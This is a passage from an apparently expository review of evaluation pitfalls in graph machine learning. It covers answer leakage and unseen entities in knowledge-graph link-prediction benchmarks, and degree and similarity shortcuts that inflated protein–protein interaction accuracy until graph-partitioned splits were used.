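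A model also has to reject nodes for the right reason, which is difficult to ensure on a graph. A common rule is to reject an item when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. Bazhenov and colleagues tested how well this measure of uncertainty separated shifted nodes from familiar ones on their structural splits. The AUC was 0.81 for popularity, 0.86 for locality and 0.52 for density, which is hardly better than chance. The shifted nodes were unusual mainly because of their position in the graph, and the classifier could still label most of them correctly. A structured split with unseen classes combines unusual positions with unfamiliar classes. If the unseen classes lie in a remote part of the graph, a model can reject them for being remote, and it will also reject nodes there that belong to familiar classes.

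Classifying shifted nodes well may even conflict with recognising them as shifted. Bazhenov and colleagues changed their network to rely less on neighbouring nodes. In the popularity splits, the new version classified the shifted nodes better on five of seven datasets and equally well on the other two, but it was worse at recognising them as shifted on all seven. They suggest that a model generalises by making unfamiliar nodes look familiar, which removes the signal that a rejection rule relies on.

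An open-set test on a graph has to be inductive if it is meant to represent classes that do not exist yet. In a transductive test, the nodes of the "unknown" class are in the graph throughout training, so a GNN mixes their attributes into its representations of their neighbours. Kim and colleagues avoid this by adding the missing-class nodes and their edges to each client's graph only at test time.

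## Knowledge graphs: leaked answers and entities never seen in training

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). Heads and tails are entities, which form the nodes of the graph, and each triple is an edge labeled with its relation. Most knowledge graphs have large gaps. More than 66% of the people in Freebase and DBpedia, two large public knowledge graphs, have no recorded birthplace, according to *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017). Link prediction aims to fill such gaps.

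To test a model, researchers hold out some triples and hide each end in turn. The triple (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) gives two questions, (Marie Curie, born in, ?) and (?, born in, Warsaw). For each question, the model scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer. These entities are the candidate labels, and a benchmark can have tens of thousands of them. A split normally divides the triples, not the entities, so one entity may appear in every part.

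### Scoring a ranked list

Suppose the question is (Marie Curie, won, ?) and the held-out answer is the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The model scores the Nobel Prize in Physics highest, then the Copley Medal, then the chemistry prize, so the raw rank of the answer is 3. But the graph records that Curie also won the physics prize, so counting it as a mistake would be unfair. Researchers therefore usually report the filtered rank, which skips every other answer that the graph lists as true. Here the filtered rank is 2, because Curie never won the Copley Medal and it stays in the list.

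Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and Hits@k turn ranks into a score. MRR is the average of 1/rank, and Hits@k is the share of questions whose answer ranks k or better. If three questions have ranks 2, 1 and 20, MRR is (0.5 + 1 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.52, Hits@1 is 33% and Hits@10 is 67%. Both measures depend almost entirely on the top of the list. If the third answer had ranked 20,000th, MRR would have fallen by less than 0.02 and neither Hits figure would have changed.

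### Answers already in the training set

WN18 and FB15k were the standard benchmarks for years. WN18 has 40,943 entities, which are word senses from the lexical database WordNet, and FB15k has 14,951 entities from Freebase, with many facts about films, awards and sport. Both graphs often record the same link twice, once in each direction. In WN18, for example, the relation "hypernym" links a word to a broader one, and "hyponym" links the broader word back. If the test question is (feline, hyponym, ?) and the training set contains (cat, hypernym, feline), the model only has to reverse a training fact.

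*Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (Toutanova and Chen, 2015) reports that 94.0% of test triples in WN18 and 80.9% in FB15k connect two entities that already had a direct link in training. Dettmers and colleagues repeat these figures as the share of inverse relations, which is slightly too strong because the count includes any link in either direction. For example, a test fact that a person works in a city would be counted if the training set included the fact that the person lives there.

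Toutanova and Chen also built a simple model that used only such direct links and learned which relations tend to occur together. On FB15k it reached an MRR of 0.79. The best of their embedding models, which learn a vector (a list of numbers) for each entity and relation, reached 0.66.

Dettmers and colleagues used an even simpler method, a rule with no learned vectors. It treats two relations as inverses if nearly every triple of one has a reversed counterpart in the other. Because some counterparts will be in the validation and test sets, the required share is 0.99 minus the share of facts held out, or about 92% for WN18. For a test question, the rule looks for an inverse fact and puts the entity it finds at the top of the ranking. If there is none, it assigns a random rank.

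The table gives the MRR of this rule and three embedding models on five datasets. Dettmers and colleagues recommend the last three datasets instead of WN18 and FB15k.

| Dataset | Inverse rule | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18 | 0.963 | 0.822 | 0.941 | 0.943 |
| FB15k | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.692 | 0.657 |
| WN18RR | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.010 | 0.241 | 0.247 | 0.325 |
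| YAGO3-10 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

On WN18 the rule had the highest MRR of any method in the comparison. On FB15k its MRR was level with ConvE's, though the best published model reached 0.725. The rule could do little else, and on FB15k it ranked the correct answer 2,501st on average, compared with 51st for ConvE. MRR hardly reflected this gap, even though the rule was guessing on about a third of the questions.

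### Removing the leak

Toutanova and Chen derived a harder dataset, now known as FB15k-237, from FB15k. They kept the 401 most frequent relations and looked for pairs of relations whose linked entities overlapped by at least 97%, in the same or the reverse direction. Keeping one relation from each set of overlapping relations left 237. They then deleted every validation and test triple whose two entities were still directly linked in training.

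The ranking of the models reversed. The direct-link model's MRR fell from 0.79 to 0.06, while the best embedding model's fell from 0.66 to 0.27. Researchers choosing a method by its FB15k score would therefore have picked the one that had learned least about the entities.

Toutanova and Chen acknowledge that this repair has a drawback, because direct links can be legitimate evidence. Someone who lives in a city may well work there, and a real system would use that fact. Because no test pair in FB15k-237 has a direct link, the dataset doesn't test this kind of inference.

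It also remains easy because a model can score fairly well without using the known entity in the question. One that ranked candidates by how often they filled the same slot of the same relation in training reached an MRR of 0.235, not far below the 0.266 of the best embedding model at the time.

Dettmers and colleagues made WN18RR from WN18 by similar means, reducing 18 relations to 11. Their own rule still scores 0.35 on it, about four-fifths of what the embedding models achieve, because some relations, such as "similar to", are their own inverses and a search for pairs of inverse relations does not catch them. Deleting test pairs with a direct link in training would have removed the questions that the rule answers through these relations, so the procedure for WN18RR evidently did not include that step.

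A dataset can leak answers even if the inverse rule scores low on it. The rule scores only 0.01 on YAGO3-10, but *CoDEx* (Safavi and Koutra, 2020) cites later work that found this dataset too easy because many of its relations duplicate one another in the same direction.

### Entities without a single training fact

WN18RR has a second defect, probably caused by the repair itself, which is that some entities in its test set never appear in its training set. For example, suppose the word "margay", a small wild cat, occurs in only two triples of WN18, with (margay, hypernym, wildcat) in the test set and (wildcat, hyponym, margay) in the training set. The training triple reveals the test answer. Deleting the relation "hyponym" removes this leak, but it also removes the only training triple that contains "margay".

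The dataset sizes fit this explanation. The training, validation and test sets of WN18RR are each 61–63% as large as those of WN18, as expected if WN18RR kept the original split and only dropped relations. The two datasets have the same number of entities. An entity occurs on average in 4.5 triples in WN18RR, compared with 7.4 in WN18 and about 43 in FB15k-237.

Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2020) report in *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* that 212 entities in the WN18RR test set do not occur in training, which makes about 6.7% of the test facts impossible to predict reasonably. The documentation for *load_wn18rr* in the software library AmpliGraph lists 209 such entities in 210 of the 3,134 test triples, which is also 6.7%. For FB15k-237, AmpliGraph's documentation lists only 28 test triples with unseen entities out of 20,466, or 0.14%.

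The losses described so far came from moving whole groups of items together. This split assigns facts one at a time but still loses labels, because some labels have only one fact. When that fact goes to the test set, the label has none left for training.

TransE, one of the simplest embedding models, shows why such an entity gets an arbitrary rank. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2020) describes models of this type as look-ups in a table with one row, or vector, per entity. TransE scores a triple by how close the head's vector plus the relation's vector comes to the tail's vector. The vectors start as random numbers, and training moves them so that the recorded triples score well. If an entity has no training triple, nothing pulls its vector towards the right place, so its distance from any other entity depends on its random starting point.

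In practice, an entity with no training facts may rank worse than random. Many models also learn from false triples, made by replacing an entity in a true triple with a wrong one. ConvE scores every entity at once as a possible answer to each training question and treats all but the recorded answers as wrong. An entity with no training facts is therefore treated as wrong for every question, so the model learns to give it low scores.

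The effect on the scores has a simple upper limit. With 40,943 candidates, a random rank has an expected reciprocal of about 0.0003, and the chance of a place in the top ten is about 0.02%. Both are effectively zero. If all the questions from the 210 triples score zero, even a perfect model gets at most 0.933 on MRR and on Hits@k, which is the ceiling of 1 − u with 6.7% of the test out of reach. For a weaker model the loss is smaller in absolute terms:

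| | Reported for ConvE | Implied score on the other 93.3% | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRR | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Hits@10 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.04 |

The true loss is probably smaller, because each triple gives two questions. In one, the unseen entity is the answer, and a model can find it only by luck. In the other, the unseen entity is given, and the answer is usually an entity the model saw in training. The model's vector for the given entity is useless, but the model can still rank the most common answers for that relation first. Strictly, u is therefore about 3.4% of the questions, and another 3.4% are harder than they should be.

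Random ranks worsen the average rank much more than they worsen MRR. A random rank among 40,943 candidates is 20,472 on average, so ranking 6.7% of test triples at random adds about 1,370 to the mean. That could account for a third of ConvE's average rank of 4,187 on WN18RR.

In the GitHub thread *About WN18RR*, a user pointed out the missing entities. The dataset's author confirmed the problem but left the data unchanged because other papers had already used it. He argued that scores stay comparable as long as everyone keeps the unpredictable triples and ranks them in the same way. This is right for embedding models, since they all lose about the same share of their score and their order should not change.

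But AmpliGraph's loader removes the 210 test triples by default. A model with an MRR of 0.43 on the full test set could score 0.46 after the removal, a difference three times the gap between ComplEx and DistMult in the table above. Anyone comparing WN18RR scores from two papers has to know which version of the test set each paper used.

The way ties are ranked can produce an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a program fills the missing rows of the table with zeros. DistMult multiplies the vectors of head, relation and tail, so if the known entity's vector is all zeros, every candidate scores exactly zero. Rossi and colleagues list several ways to rank tied candidates, and the most lenient puts the correct answer first. Under that rule, the model would get a perfect score on about 3.4% of the questions, those where the known entity has no trained vector.

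### Guaranteeing coverage

The most common remedy is to make sure that every entity in the test set also appears in a training fact. CoDEx, a set of three benchmarks that Safavi and Koutra extracted from Wikidata, has only entities and relations from the training set in its validation and test sets. It also removes inverse relations using a stricter criterion than FB15k-237's, dropping a relation if the overlap is more than 50%.

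The rule about the test set had little effect, because Safavi and Koutra had already removed rare entities from the whole dataset. They kept only a part of the graph in which every entity has at least k links to other entities in that part, with k equal to 15, 10 or 5 for the small, medium and large versions. Since 90% of the facts go to training, an entity with five facts has a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.1^5) of being missing from training.

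Before filtering, the dataset had 380,038 entities and about 1.16 million facts. The large version keeps 53% of the facts but only 21% of the entities, and the small version keeps about 0.5% of the entities. The best MRR is 0.465 on the small version, 0.337 on the medium and 0.309 on the large. Part of the decline must come from the longer list of candidates, which grows from 2,034 in the small version to 77,951 in the large, but the scores also fall as sparser entities are included.

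Other researchers leave the rare entities in the graph and adjust the split. *Splitting*, from the documentation of the software library PyKEEN, describes two ways to do this. The default method first puts one triple for each entity into training and divides the rest at random. The alternative, cleanup, divides all the triples at random and then moves some into training until every entity and relation occurs there. One version of cleanup moves every triple that contains a missing entity or relation at once. The other moves one such triple at random, checks again and repeats, which is slower but may move fewer. Both versions can leave the test set smaller than the user asked for.

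On WN18RR, the two versions would differ little, since nearly every missing entity has only one test triple. The move would shrink the test set by about 210 triples, or 6.7%.

All of these rules restrict testing most for entities with few facts. An entity with only one fact always has that fact in training, so it never appears in the test. An entity with two facts can have at most one of them tested, while an entity with a hundred facts is barely affected. The score therefore describes well-documented entities better than obscure ones, even though the obscure ones have the most missing facts. Rossi and colleagues had already criticised standard test sets for giving a few frequent entities too much weight, and a coverage rule adds to that imbalance.

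A group of datasets made from FB15k-237 gives an idea of how large the cost can be. Their makers kept 50%, 20% or 10% of the training facts in order to imitate sparser graphs. Arun, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *SEMMA*, list the sizes:

| Training facts kept | Entities | Test facts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14,541 | 20,466 |
| 50% | 14,149 | 20,324 |
| 20% | 13,166 | 19,776 |
| 10% | 11,512 | 18,150 |

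The test set shrinks along with the training set, as it would under a coverage rule. At 10%, a fifth of the entities and 11% of the test facts are gone, so a model's score on the sparsest version leaves out the entities that sparsity affected most.

Coverage rules are still common. Tran and Takasu (2025), in *KG20C & KG20C-QA*, present a graph of computer science papers, authors and venues in which every entity in the test set also occurs in training, "so that embeddings can be learned". The rule is there for the model's training, and it suits only some uses of the graph. A system that fills gaps in the records of known authors encounters few unseen entities, so the rule suits it well enough. But a system that has to place newly published papers encounters them every day, and this benchmark would not measure how well it handles them.

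Researchers who use a coverage rule could at least report the share of facts it removed and break the score down by the number of training facts per entity. A much lower score on entities with one or two training facts would suggest that the model may also do poorly on entities with none.

### Making new entities the object of the test

An inductive benchmark deliberately includes entities that are absent from training. The best-known ones come from a 2020 paper by Teru and colleagues, who made four versions each of FB15k-237, WN18RR and NELL-995, a graph of facts that a program collected from the web. PyKEEN's *Inductive Link Prediction* explains that in each of these twelve datasets, the training graph and the graph used at test time share no entities, but every relation in the test graph also occurs in training. Vectors learned for the training entities therefore can't be used to make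 predictions on the test graph.

The new entities come with some known facts. In the smallest WordNet version, the model trains on 5,410 facts about 2,746 entities. At test time it receives 1,618 facts about 922 new entities and has to predict 373 more. It can do this by learning patterns that apply to any entity, for example that a person's country of birth is usually the country of the city where the person was born. Inductive methods do not help with the 212 entities in WN18RR that have no known facts, because the patterns have nothing to apply to. A model that reads the words' definitions might still succeed.

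A benchmark can still be flawed when its test entities never appear in training. *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion* (Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang, 2024) tested Personalized PageRank on the inductive datasets. This method ranks entities by the random walk used in the locality split, except that the walker keeps returning to the known entity in the question. It was competitive on most of the datasets even though it ignores relations and so gives the same ranking for "born in" and "died in".

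Such a method works only if the right answers tend to lie closer to the known entity than the wrong ones do. Shomer and colleagues traced this shortcut to how researchers had sampled the datasets from older benchmarks. They built new datasets by partitioning the graph, which reduced the shortcut, and most methods scored lower on them.

Some benchmarks include new relations as well as new entities. ULTRA, a model published in 2024, was designed for this setting. It stores no vectors for particular entities or relations. From each input graph, it builds a second graph whose nodes are the relations and whose edges record how the relations connect, for instance that the tail of one is often the head of another. It learns general patterns in these second graphs and can then apply them to a knowledge graph it was not trained on.

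Arun and colleagues found a case where this fails. They removed some relations from the test graph and tested models only on those, so the models had no examples of how these relations connect to others. ULTRA then gave identical answers for different relations, and its MRR on one dataset was 0.025. Their own model, SEMMA, also uses a description of each relation written by a language model. It reached 0.058, which is still very low. As with an unseen entity, a model needs some information about an unseen relation, from either the graph or text.

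### Test facts in the pretraining data

ULTRA was pretrained on FB15k-237, WN18RR and the medium version of CoDEx, then tested on 54 other datasets without further training. Arun and colleagues found that 30 of the 54 test graphs shared at least one triple with the pretraining data. Some of the shared triples were background facts given to the model at test time, and others were the test questions themselves, with their answers.

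The overlap arises because most of the benchmarks draw on Freebase, WordNet, Wikidata or NELL. Three of the 54 are the thinned versions of FB15k-237 in the table above, so pretraining on the full dataset included the facts that their makers had deleted to make them sparse. In the inductive versions of WN18RR and FB15k-237, the test entities are absent from the dataset's own training graph, but many may not be new to a model pretrained on the parent dataset, so "unseen" has to mean absent from everything the model was trained on.

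It is harder to say how much the overlap helped. ULTRA has no table of entity vectors that could store a fact such as Curie's birth in Warsaw. Even SEMMA, which extends ULTRA, has only about 227,000 parameters, less than half the number of pretraining facts (roughly 545,000). Memorising single facts should be much harder for such a model than for an embedding model, though it could still adapt to the structure of the graphs it trained on.

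Arun and colleagues tested both models again on 22 graphs that they considered free of overlap. (Removing 30 from 54 would leave 24, so they must have excluded two more.) ULTRA's average MRR was 0.347, compared with 0.365 on all 54. Its average fell from 0.428 to 0.347 on graphs with new entities but known relations, and rose from 0.344 to 0.388 on graphs with new relations too. These averages cover different sets of graphs, and some graphs are harder than others, so the changes do not measure leakage.

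SEMMA's lead over ULTRA shrank from 0.009 to 0.006, which is no larger than the standard deviation between runs on the smaller set. Arun and colleagues conclude that SEMMA's advantage remains, but the evidence for it is weaker on the clean graphs. They also call for benchmarks from sources that nobody has used for pretraining. Measuring the leak directly would require pretraining the model again without the shared triples and testing it on the same 54 graphs.

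## Protein interactions: accuracy near 95% that fell to chance under a graph partition

Proteins carry out many of their functions by binding to one another, but laboratory tests of which pairs bind are slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore built many models that take the amino acid sequences of two proteins and predict whether they bind. The known interactions form a graph, with proteins as nodes and interactions as edges, so the task is again link prediction, but the model outputs a yes-or-no label for each pair instead of a ranked list of entities.

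Both labels occur in every part of any reasonable split, so the unseen-label share u is zero. Individual proteins can still have gaps in label coverage, because a protein in the test set may have no pairs in the training set, or its training pairs may all have the same label.

### Three kinds of test pair

When a pair is held out for testing, its proteins can still appear in training pairs. Suppose a random split puts 20% of pairs in the test set. If a protein occurs in d pairs and one of them is a test pair, the chance that all the others are too is 0.2^(d − 1), the same formula as for labels spread over clusters. A popular yeast dataset has 2,497 proteins and about 11,200 pairs, so the average protein occurs in about nine pairs, and for such a protein the chance is about 1 in 390,000.

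Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, sorted test pairs into three classes:

- C1: both proteins also occur in training pairs.
- C2: only one of them does.
- C3: neither does.

They ran seven prediction methods on yeast and human data and found significant differences between the classes, many of them large. They also checked which classes an ordinary cross-validation tests. In cross-validation, each random part of the data serves once as the test set. More than 99% of the test pairs were C1. Among all 240.8 million possible pairs of human proteins, only 19.2% were C1, while 49.2% were C2 and 31.6% were C3. (A protein counted as seen if it had a high-confidence interaction in public databases, which was true of about 44% of human proteins.)

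Park and Marcotte accepted random splits for researchers interested only in C1 pairs, provided the paper states that limit. For general-purpose methods, they asked for a separate score for each class. Some researchers did this. For example, *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction*, the 2019 paper on a method called DeepFE, includes results for all three classes. Most researchers kept to one random split or cross-validation.

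### Six methods and seven datasets

Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024), in *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, reviewed 32 methods, most of which had reported extraordinary accuracy. Only 12 had public code. From these they chose six deep-learning methods that use nothing but sequences and that they could get to run: Richoux-FC, Richoux-LSTM, DeepFE, PIPR, D-SCRIPT and Topsy-Turvy. They trained and tested all six on seven datasets, for which earlier papers had reported these results:

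| Dataset | Organism | Pairs | Median accuracy in earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUANG | Human | 6,690 | 98.43% |
| GUO | Yeast | 11,162 | 94.75% |
| DU | Yeast | 34,512 | 92.50% |
| PAN | Human | 62,962 | 96.82% |
| RICHOUX-REGULAR | Human | 79,868 | 88.10% |
| RICHOUX-STRICT | Human | 68,664 | 77.29% |
| D-SCRIPT UNBALANCED | Human | 426,492 | AUPR of 0.56 only |

In the first six datasets, half the pairs interact, so random guessing is 50% accurate. The last has ten non-interacting pairs for each interacting one. AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, is roughly the average precision as one goes down a model's list of pairs from most to least confident. A random ranking gets an AUPR equal to the share of positives, 0.09 here, so 0.56 is much better than chance.

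Such accuracies were suspicious because binding depends on the three-dimensional shapes of both proteins, which are hard to infer from sequences. Bernett and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might recognise patterns that make two proteins fit together, such as matching binding sites. They might have learned in training that certain proteins interact a lot. Or they might predict the same interactions for a protein as for training proteins with similar sequences.

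To test the last two explanations, they added baselines that cannot learn anything about binding sites. SPRINT, an older program, checks whether a pair resembles known interacting pairs. Six others were standard classifiers (random forests and support vector machines) whose only input was a compressed list of each protein's similarity to all other proteins. The last two used no sequences. They passed the training labels along the edges of a graph in which each node is a pair of proteins and an edge joins two pairs that share a protein.

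### Random split: one-sided labels

With a random 80/20 split, most of these simple baselines did about as well as the deep models on the larger datasets. D-SCRIPT and Topsy-Turvy did worse because they overfitted and classified nearly every pair as non-interacting until Bernett and colleagues stopped their training earlier.

Scores were highest on HUANG and PAN, where most proteins have only interacting or only non-interacting pairs. This one-sidedness comes from how researchers choose the non-interacting pairs. Databases contain few confirmed non-interactions, so researchers usually pair up proteins that have no recorded interaction with each other. In real interaction data, a few proteins (hubs) have very many partners and most have few, but the non-interacting pairs in HUANG and PAN are spread evenly over the proteins.

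Suppose a dataset has 1,000 proteins, 10,000 interacting pairs and 10,000 non-interacting pairs spread evenly across the proteins, so each protein is in about 20 non-interacting pairs. About 91% of the pairs that include a hub with 200 partners are interacting, compared with 9% for a protein with 2 partners. A model can do well by answering "yes" for hubs and "no" for the others, without considering whether the two proteins fit together.

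Bernett and colleagues estimated the accuracy this shortcut could reach. In HUANG, 87% of the interacting test pairs involve a protein with mainly interacting pairs in training, and 86% of the non-interacting ones involve a protein with mainly non-interacting pairs. A model that gets all of these right and guesses on the rest has an accuracy of 86.5% + 13.5% / 2 = 93.25%. The same calculation gives 95.5% for PAN. Both figures are close to what most methods scored. They are slight overestimates, since a pair can combine a hub with a protein of the opposite kind.

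Every method did much worse on RICHOUX-STRICT, whose test set was designed to avoid hubs. The shortcut still applies to 40% of the interacting and 51% of the non-interacting test pairs. This gives an expected accuracy of 72.75%, and most methods again scored about that.

*Towards a more accurate and reliable evaluation of machine learning protein–protein interaction* (Nogueira-Rodríguez, Glez-Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a baseline that uses only this shortcut. It learns only each protein's share of interacting pairs, yet it was competitive with more complex models. In one of the paper's two datasets, 94.4% of proteins appeared only in interacting pairs or only in non-interacting pairs. In the yeast dataset with 2,497 proteins, the figure was 14.3%, although many other proteins leaned strongly one way. One-sided labels are therefore a weaker explanation for the high scores on yeast,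 where similar sequences may have helped more.

They also propose a metric, pp_MCC, which evaluates predictions protein by protein. On a random split, pp_MCC scores fell to about the level of the ordinary metric when all test proteins were new. This makes sense because a protein's overall tendency to interact cannot separate its own interacting pairs from its non-interacting ones. Its partners' tendencies can still help separate them, so a per-protein score probably removes only part of the shortcut.

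### Rewiring: training on false interactions

To isolate the effect of hubs, Bernett and colleagues replaced the interactions in the training set with random ones, while keeping each protein's number of interactions the same on average. The new network has the same hubs, but its interactions have no biological meaning. The probability of joining two proteins is the product of their numbers of interactions, divided by the sum of those numbers over all proteins. In a network with 5,000 interactions, that sum is 10,000, so proteins with 50 and 20 interactions are joined with probability 50 × 20 / 10,000 = 10%, while two proteins with 2 interactions each are joined with probability 0.04%.

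The test set kept the real interactions. A model that had learned about binding sites should have failed, because the training set no longer showed which proteins bind. But scores fell only slightly, with accuracy as high as 97% for the deep models and 89% for the baselines. Scores were highest on HUANG and PAN, the datasets with the most one-sided labels.

This proves that the number of interactions each protein has is enough for a high score on such data, but not that models trained on the real interactions use only those numbers. It is also unclear why SPRINT, which does not use those numbers directly, still reached an AUPR of up to 0.84 on the large datasets. One possible reason is that the random network often joins hubs to other hubs, so some pairs that resemble real interactions remain.

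### Cutting the proteome in two

The third experiment removed both shortcuts at once. Bernett and colleagues built a similarity graph of the full set of human proteins, with 20,353 proteins and 1.9 million edges, each weighted by the similarity score of the two sequences, adjusted for length. They then used KaHIP, a graph-partitioning program, to split the graph into two blocks of nearly equal size (10,481 and 9,872 proteins) while keeping the total weight of the edges between them as low as possible. They did the same for yeast.

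Each interaction dataset then fell into three groups: pairs within block 0, pairs within block 1, and pairs with one protein in each. Training within block 0 and testing within block 1 makes every test pair C3 and the test proteins dissimilar to the training proteins. All methods scored at or near chance. The two baselines that pass labels between pairs with a shared protein could not have scored above chance, because no test pair shares a protein with a training pair. The deep models could use the test proteins' sequences, but their training did not help them predict interactions in block 1.

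This design roughly halves the training data, but that alone can't account for the fall to chance. The cross-block pairs provide a control because they make a training set of similar size. For PAN, the cross-block set was smaller, with 22,596 pairs compared with 31,212 within block 0. Models trained on the cross-block pairs and tested within either block generally had excellent scores. Both proteins in a within-block test pair can then appear in training, each with partners from the other block, so the pair can be C1. Smaller training sets did hurt one model, Richoux-LSTM, on the smallest datasets.

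The control doesn't show how much more data would help with new proteins. For predicting their interactions, the number of independent examples is closer to the number of distinct proteins than to the number of pairs, just as the number of independent examples in the brain recordings was closer to the 30 people recorded than to the number of recordings. About 10,000 human proteins may be too few for a model to learn general rules of binding from scratch.

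### The gold-standard dataset

Bernett and colleagues then built a dataset for others to use, called the gold standard. They split the human proteome into three blocks with KaHIP and took interactions from the HIPPIE database. Within each block, they sampled non-interacting pairs so that each protein has about as many of them as it has interactions, which removes most of the one-sidedness in its labels. They also removed proteins whose sequences were more than 40% similar to others, both within and between blocks. The dataset has 163,192 pairs for training, 59,260 for validation and 52,048 for testing. The partition minimises similarity between blocks but doesn't remove all of it, and researchers later measured what was left with DataSAIL, a splitting tool.

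The design leaves 60% of the interactions unused, because only 273,723 of the 689,735 had both proteins in the same block.

The best method on the test set, Topsy-Turvy, reached an accuracy of 56%. Bernett and colleagues call this random, which is slightly too harsh for a result on tens of thousands of pairs. Its specificity was 86%, meaning that it wrongly reported 14% of the non-interacting pairs as interacting. Together with the accuracy, this implies that it found about 26% of the real interactions, so it had learned something, but not enough to be useful.

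### How far the conclusion reaches

Bernett and colleagues conclude that these models use only sequence similarity and numbers of interactions. The experiments strongly support a narrower claim, that the models' high scores depend on having seen the test proteins, or similar ones, in training. The models may also have learned something else on the random split, because a pattern that works only among related proteins would disappear under the partition too.

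In partial contrast, *Pitfalls of machine learning models for protein–protein interaction networks* (2024) reports that a neural network using only sequences reached an AUPR of 0.68 on proteins seen in training. The result was consistent across tests with different levels of sequence similarity, so similar sequences do not seem to explain it. Because the network had seen these proteins, differences in how often they interact could still have contributed.

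The graph partition suits a model meant to find partners for a protein unlike any that biologists have studied. Most human pairs, however, involve proteins with known interactions. HIPPIE listed interactions for 17,269 proteins, about 85% of the human proteome. If all of them count as seen, about 72% of human pairs are C1 and only 2% are C3. These shares can't be compared directly with Park and Marcotte's, which counted only high-confidence interactions, but they suggest that C3 pairs are now uncommon.

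This does not justify the old scores, even for C1 pairs. A model that predicts an interaction for every pair that includes a hub is of little use to a biologist who wants to know which of 20,000 proteins bind to a particular hub. A fairer C1 test would be a random split of pairs in which every protein has equal numbers of interacting and non-interacting pairs. The gold standard balances pairs this way but also removes shared and similar proteins, so we can't tell from a low score on it how much each change contributed.

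The newer benchmark *ProtLink* (2026) includes a C2 test, in which each pair joins a held-out human protein to one seen in training. The paper states that this test does not cover proteins about which nothing is known, because the model still receives each protein's sequence and its known relatives in other species. *PRING* (2025) keeps the training and test proteins apart, as in C3, and evaluates the whole predicted network as well as single pairs. It lists eight benchmarks published from 2008 to 2021 as having leakage, including four of the datasets in the table above.

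*A robust framework for protein-protein interaction prediction with multi-objective ensemble learning* (2026) still reports an accuracy near 100%, with 99.81% on human data alongside earlier results of 94.93% to 99.10%. Before comparing such a figure with a result on the gold standard, a reader needs to know how many test pairs are C1 (both proteins also appear in training) and how strongly each protein's pairs lean toward one label.

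### Above chance, up to about 65%

Models have since scored above chance on the gold standard. Most of the gain came from protein language models, which learn from millions of sequences by predicting hidden amino acids. The most widely used, ESM-2, turns each protein into a vector (an embedding) that a classifier takes as input.

Sledzieski, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing protein language models with parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, trained a small classifier on ESM-2 embeddings and reached 63.1%. Adjusting ESM-2 itself for the task gave slightly worse results. Reim, Hartebrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction plateau*, a follow-up that includes Bernett, Blumenthal and List among its authors, put ESM-2 embeddings into several architectures. Versions of D-SCRIPT and Richoux's model that had scored near chance now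 reached about 63%. These are the main results on the gold-standard test set:

| Model | Accuracy | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Topsy-Turvy, the best in the original study | 0.56 | – |
| Small classifier on ESM-2 (Sledzieski and colleagues) | 0.631 | 0.684 |
| D-SCRIPT with ESM-2 (Reim and colleagues) | 0.628 | 0.636 |
| Richoux with ESM-2 (Reim and colleagues) | 0.633 | 0.655 |
| TUnA (Reim and colleagues) | 0.645 | 0.692 |

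Two later models, which process both sequences together, did no better than TUnA on AUPR. *PLM-interact* (Liu, Young and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.69, and *Learning the language of protein-protein interactions* (Ullanat, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reports the same score for its model, MINT. Because very different architectures score about the same, Reim and colleagues suggest that the information in ESM-2 embeddings limits performance, and that models may need other inputs, such as protein structures.

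The evidence for a fixed limit at 65% is suggestive but not conclusive. Reim and colleagues cite a model that reached 68% by adding embeddings of text about each protein. That text may mention a protein's partners or their shared function, and so could contain part of the answer. Scores also depend on which proteins are tested. Sledzieski and colleagues' small classifier scored 59.5% on the validation block and 63.1% on the test block, a gap of 3.6 points, which is about twice the range between the ESM-2 models in the table.

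Pretraining raises the same problem here as it did for ULTRA on knowledge graphs. ESM-2 was trained without interaction labels on a very large set of protein sequences, which probably included many of the test proteins or their relatives. Using it is fair when predicting interactions between proteins whose sequences are already in databases. MINT is a harder case because it was pretrained on 96 million interacting pairs from the STRING database. HIPPIE and STRING draw on some of the same sources, so MINT's pretraining data may include some of the gold-standard test pairs as interacting pairs, unless they were excluded.

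An accuracy of 65% on balanced data is also less useful than it sounds. TUnA finds 58% of the interactions with a precision of 67.2%, so it wrongly reports about 28% of the non-interacting pairs. With ten non-interacting pairs for each interacting one, as in D-SCRIPT UNBALANCED, the same error rates would make only 17% of its predicted interactions correct. AUPR also depends on this ratio, so AUPRs from different datasets are not comparable. Liu and colleagues got an AUPR of 0.69 on the gold standard, where chance is 0.5. Their model trained on human pairs got 0.706 on yeast, where the one-to-ten ratio lowers chance to 0.09. Part of the larger margin over chance on yeast comes from similar sequences, which raised the model's scores in the tests on other species.

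The choice of non-interacting pairs can change a score as much as the split does. *SNOOPPI* (Vincoff and Chatterjee, 2026) collected 5,378 pairs with experimental evidence that the two proteins do not bind, many of them mutated versions of pairs that do. TUnA and PLM-interact were near chance at separating these from the collection's interacting pairs. On another collection of non-interacting pairs, PLM-interact reached an AUC as high as 0.99.

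AlphaFold-Multimer, which predicts the structure of protein complexes, did no better on the mutated proteins, with an AUC of 0.47 on 625 mutants and their original versions. This is one of the few tests of whether structural models avoid the problem, but it is narrow. It used a single confidence score and tested whether a small mutation stops two proteins from binding, not whether two unfamiliar proteins bind.

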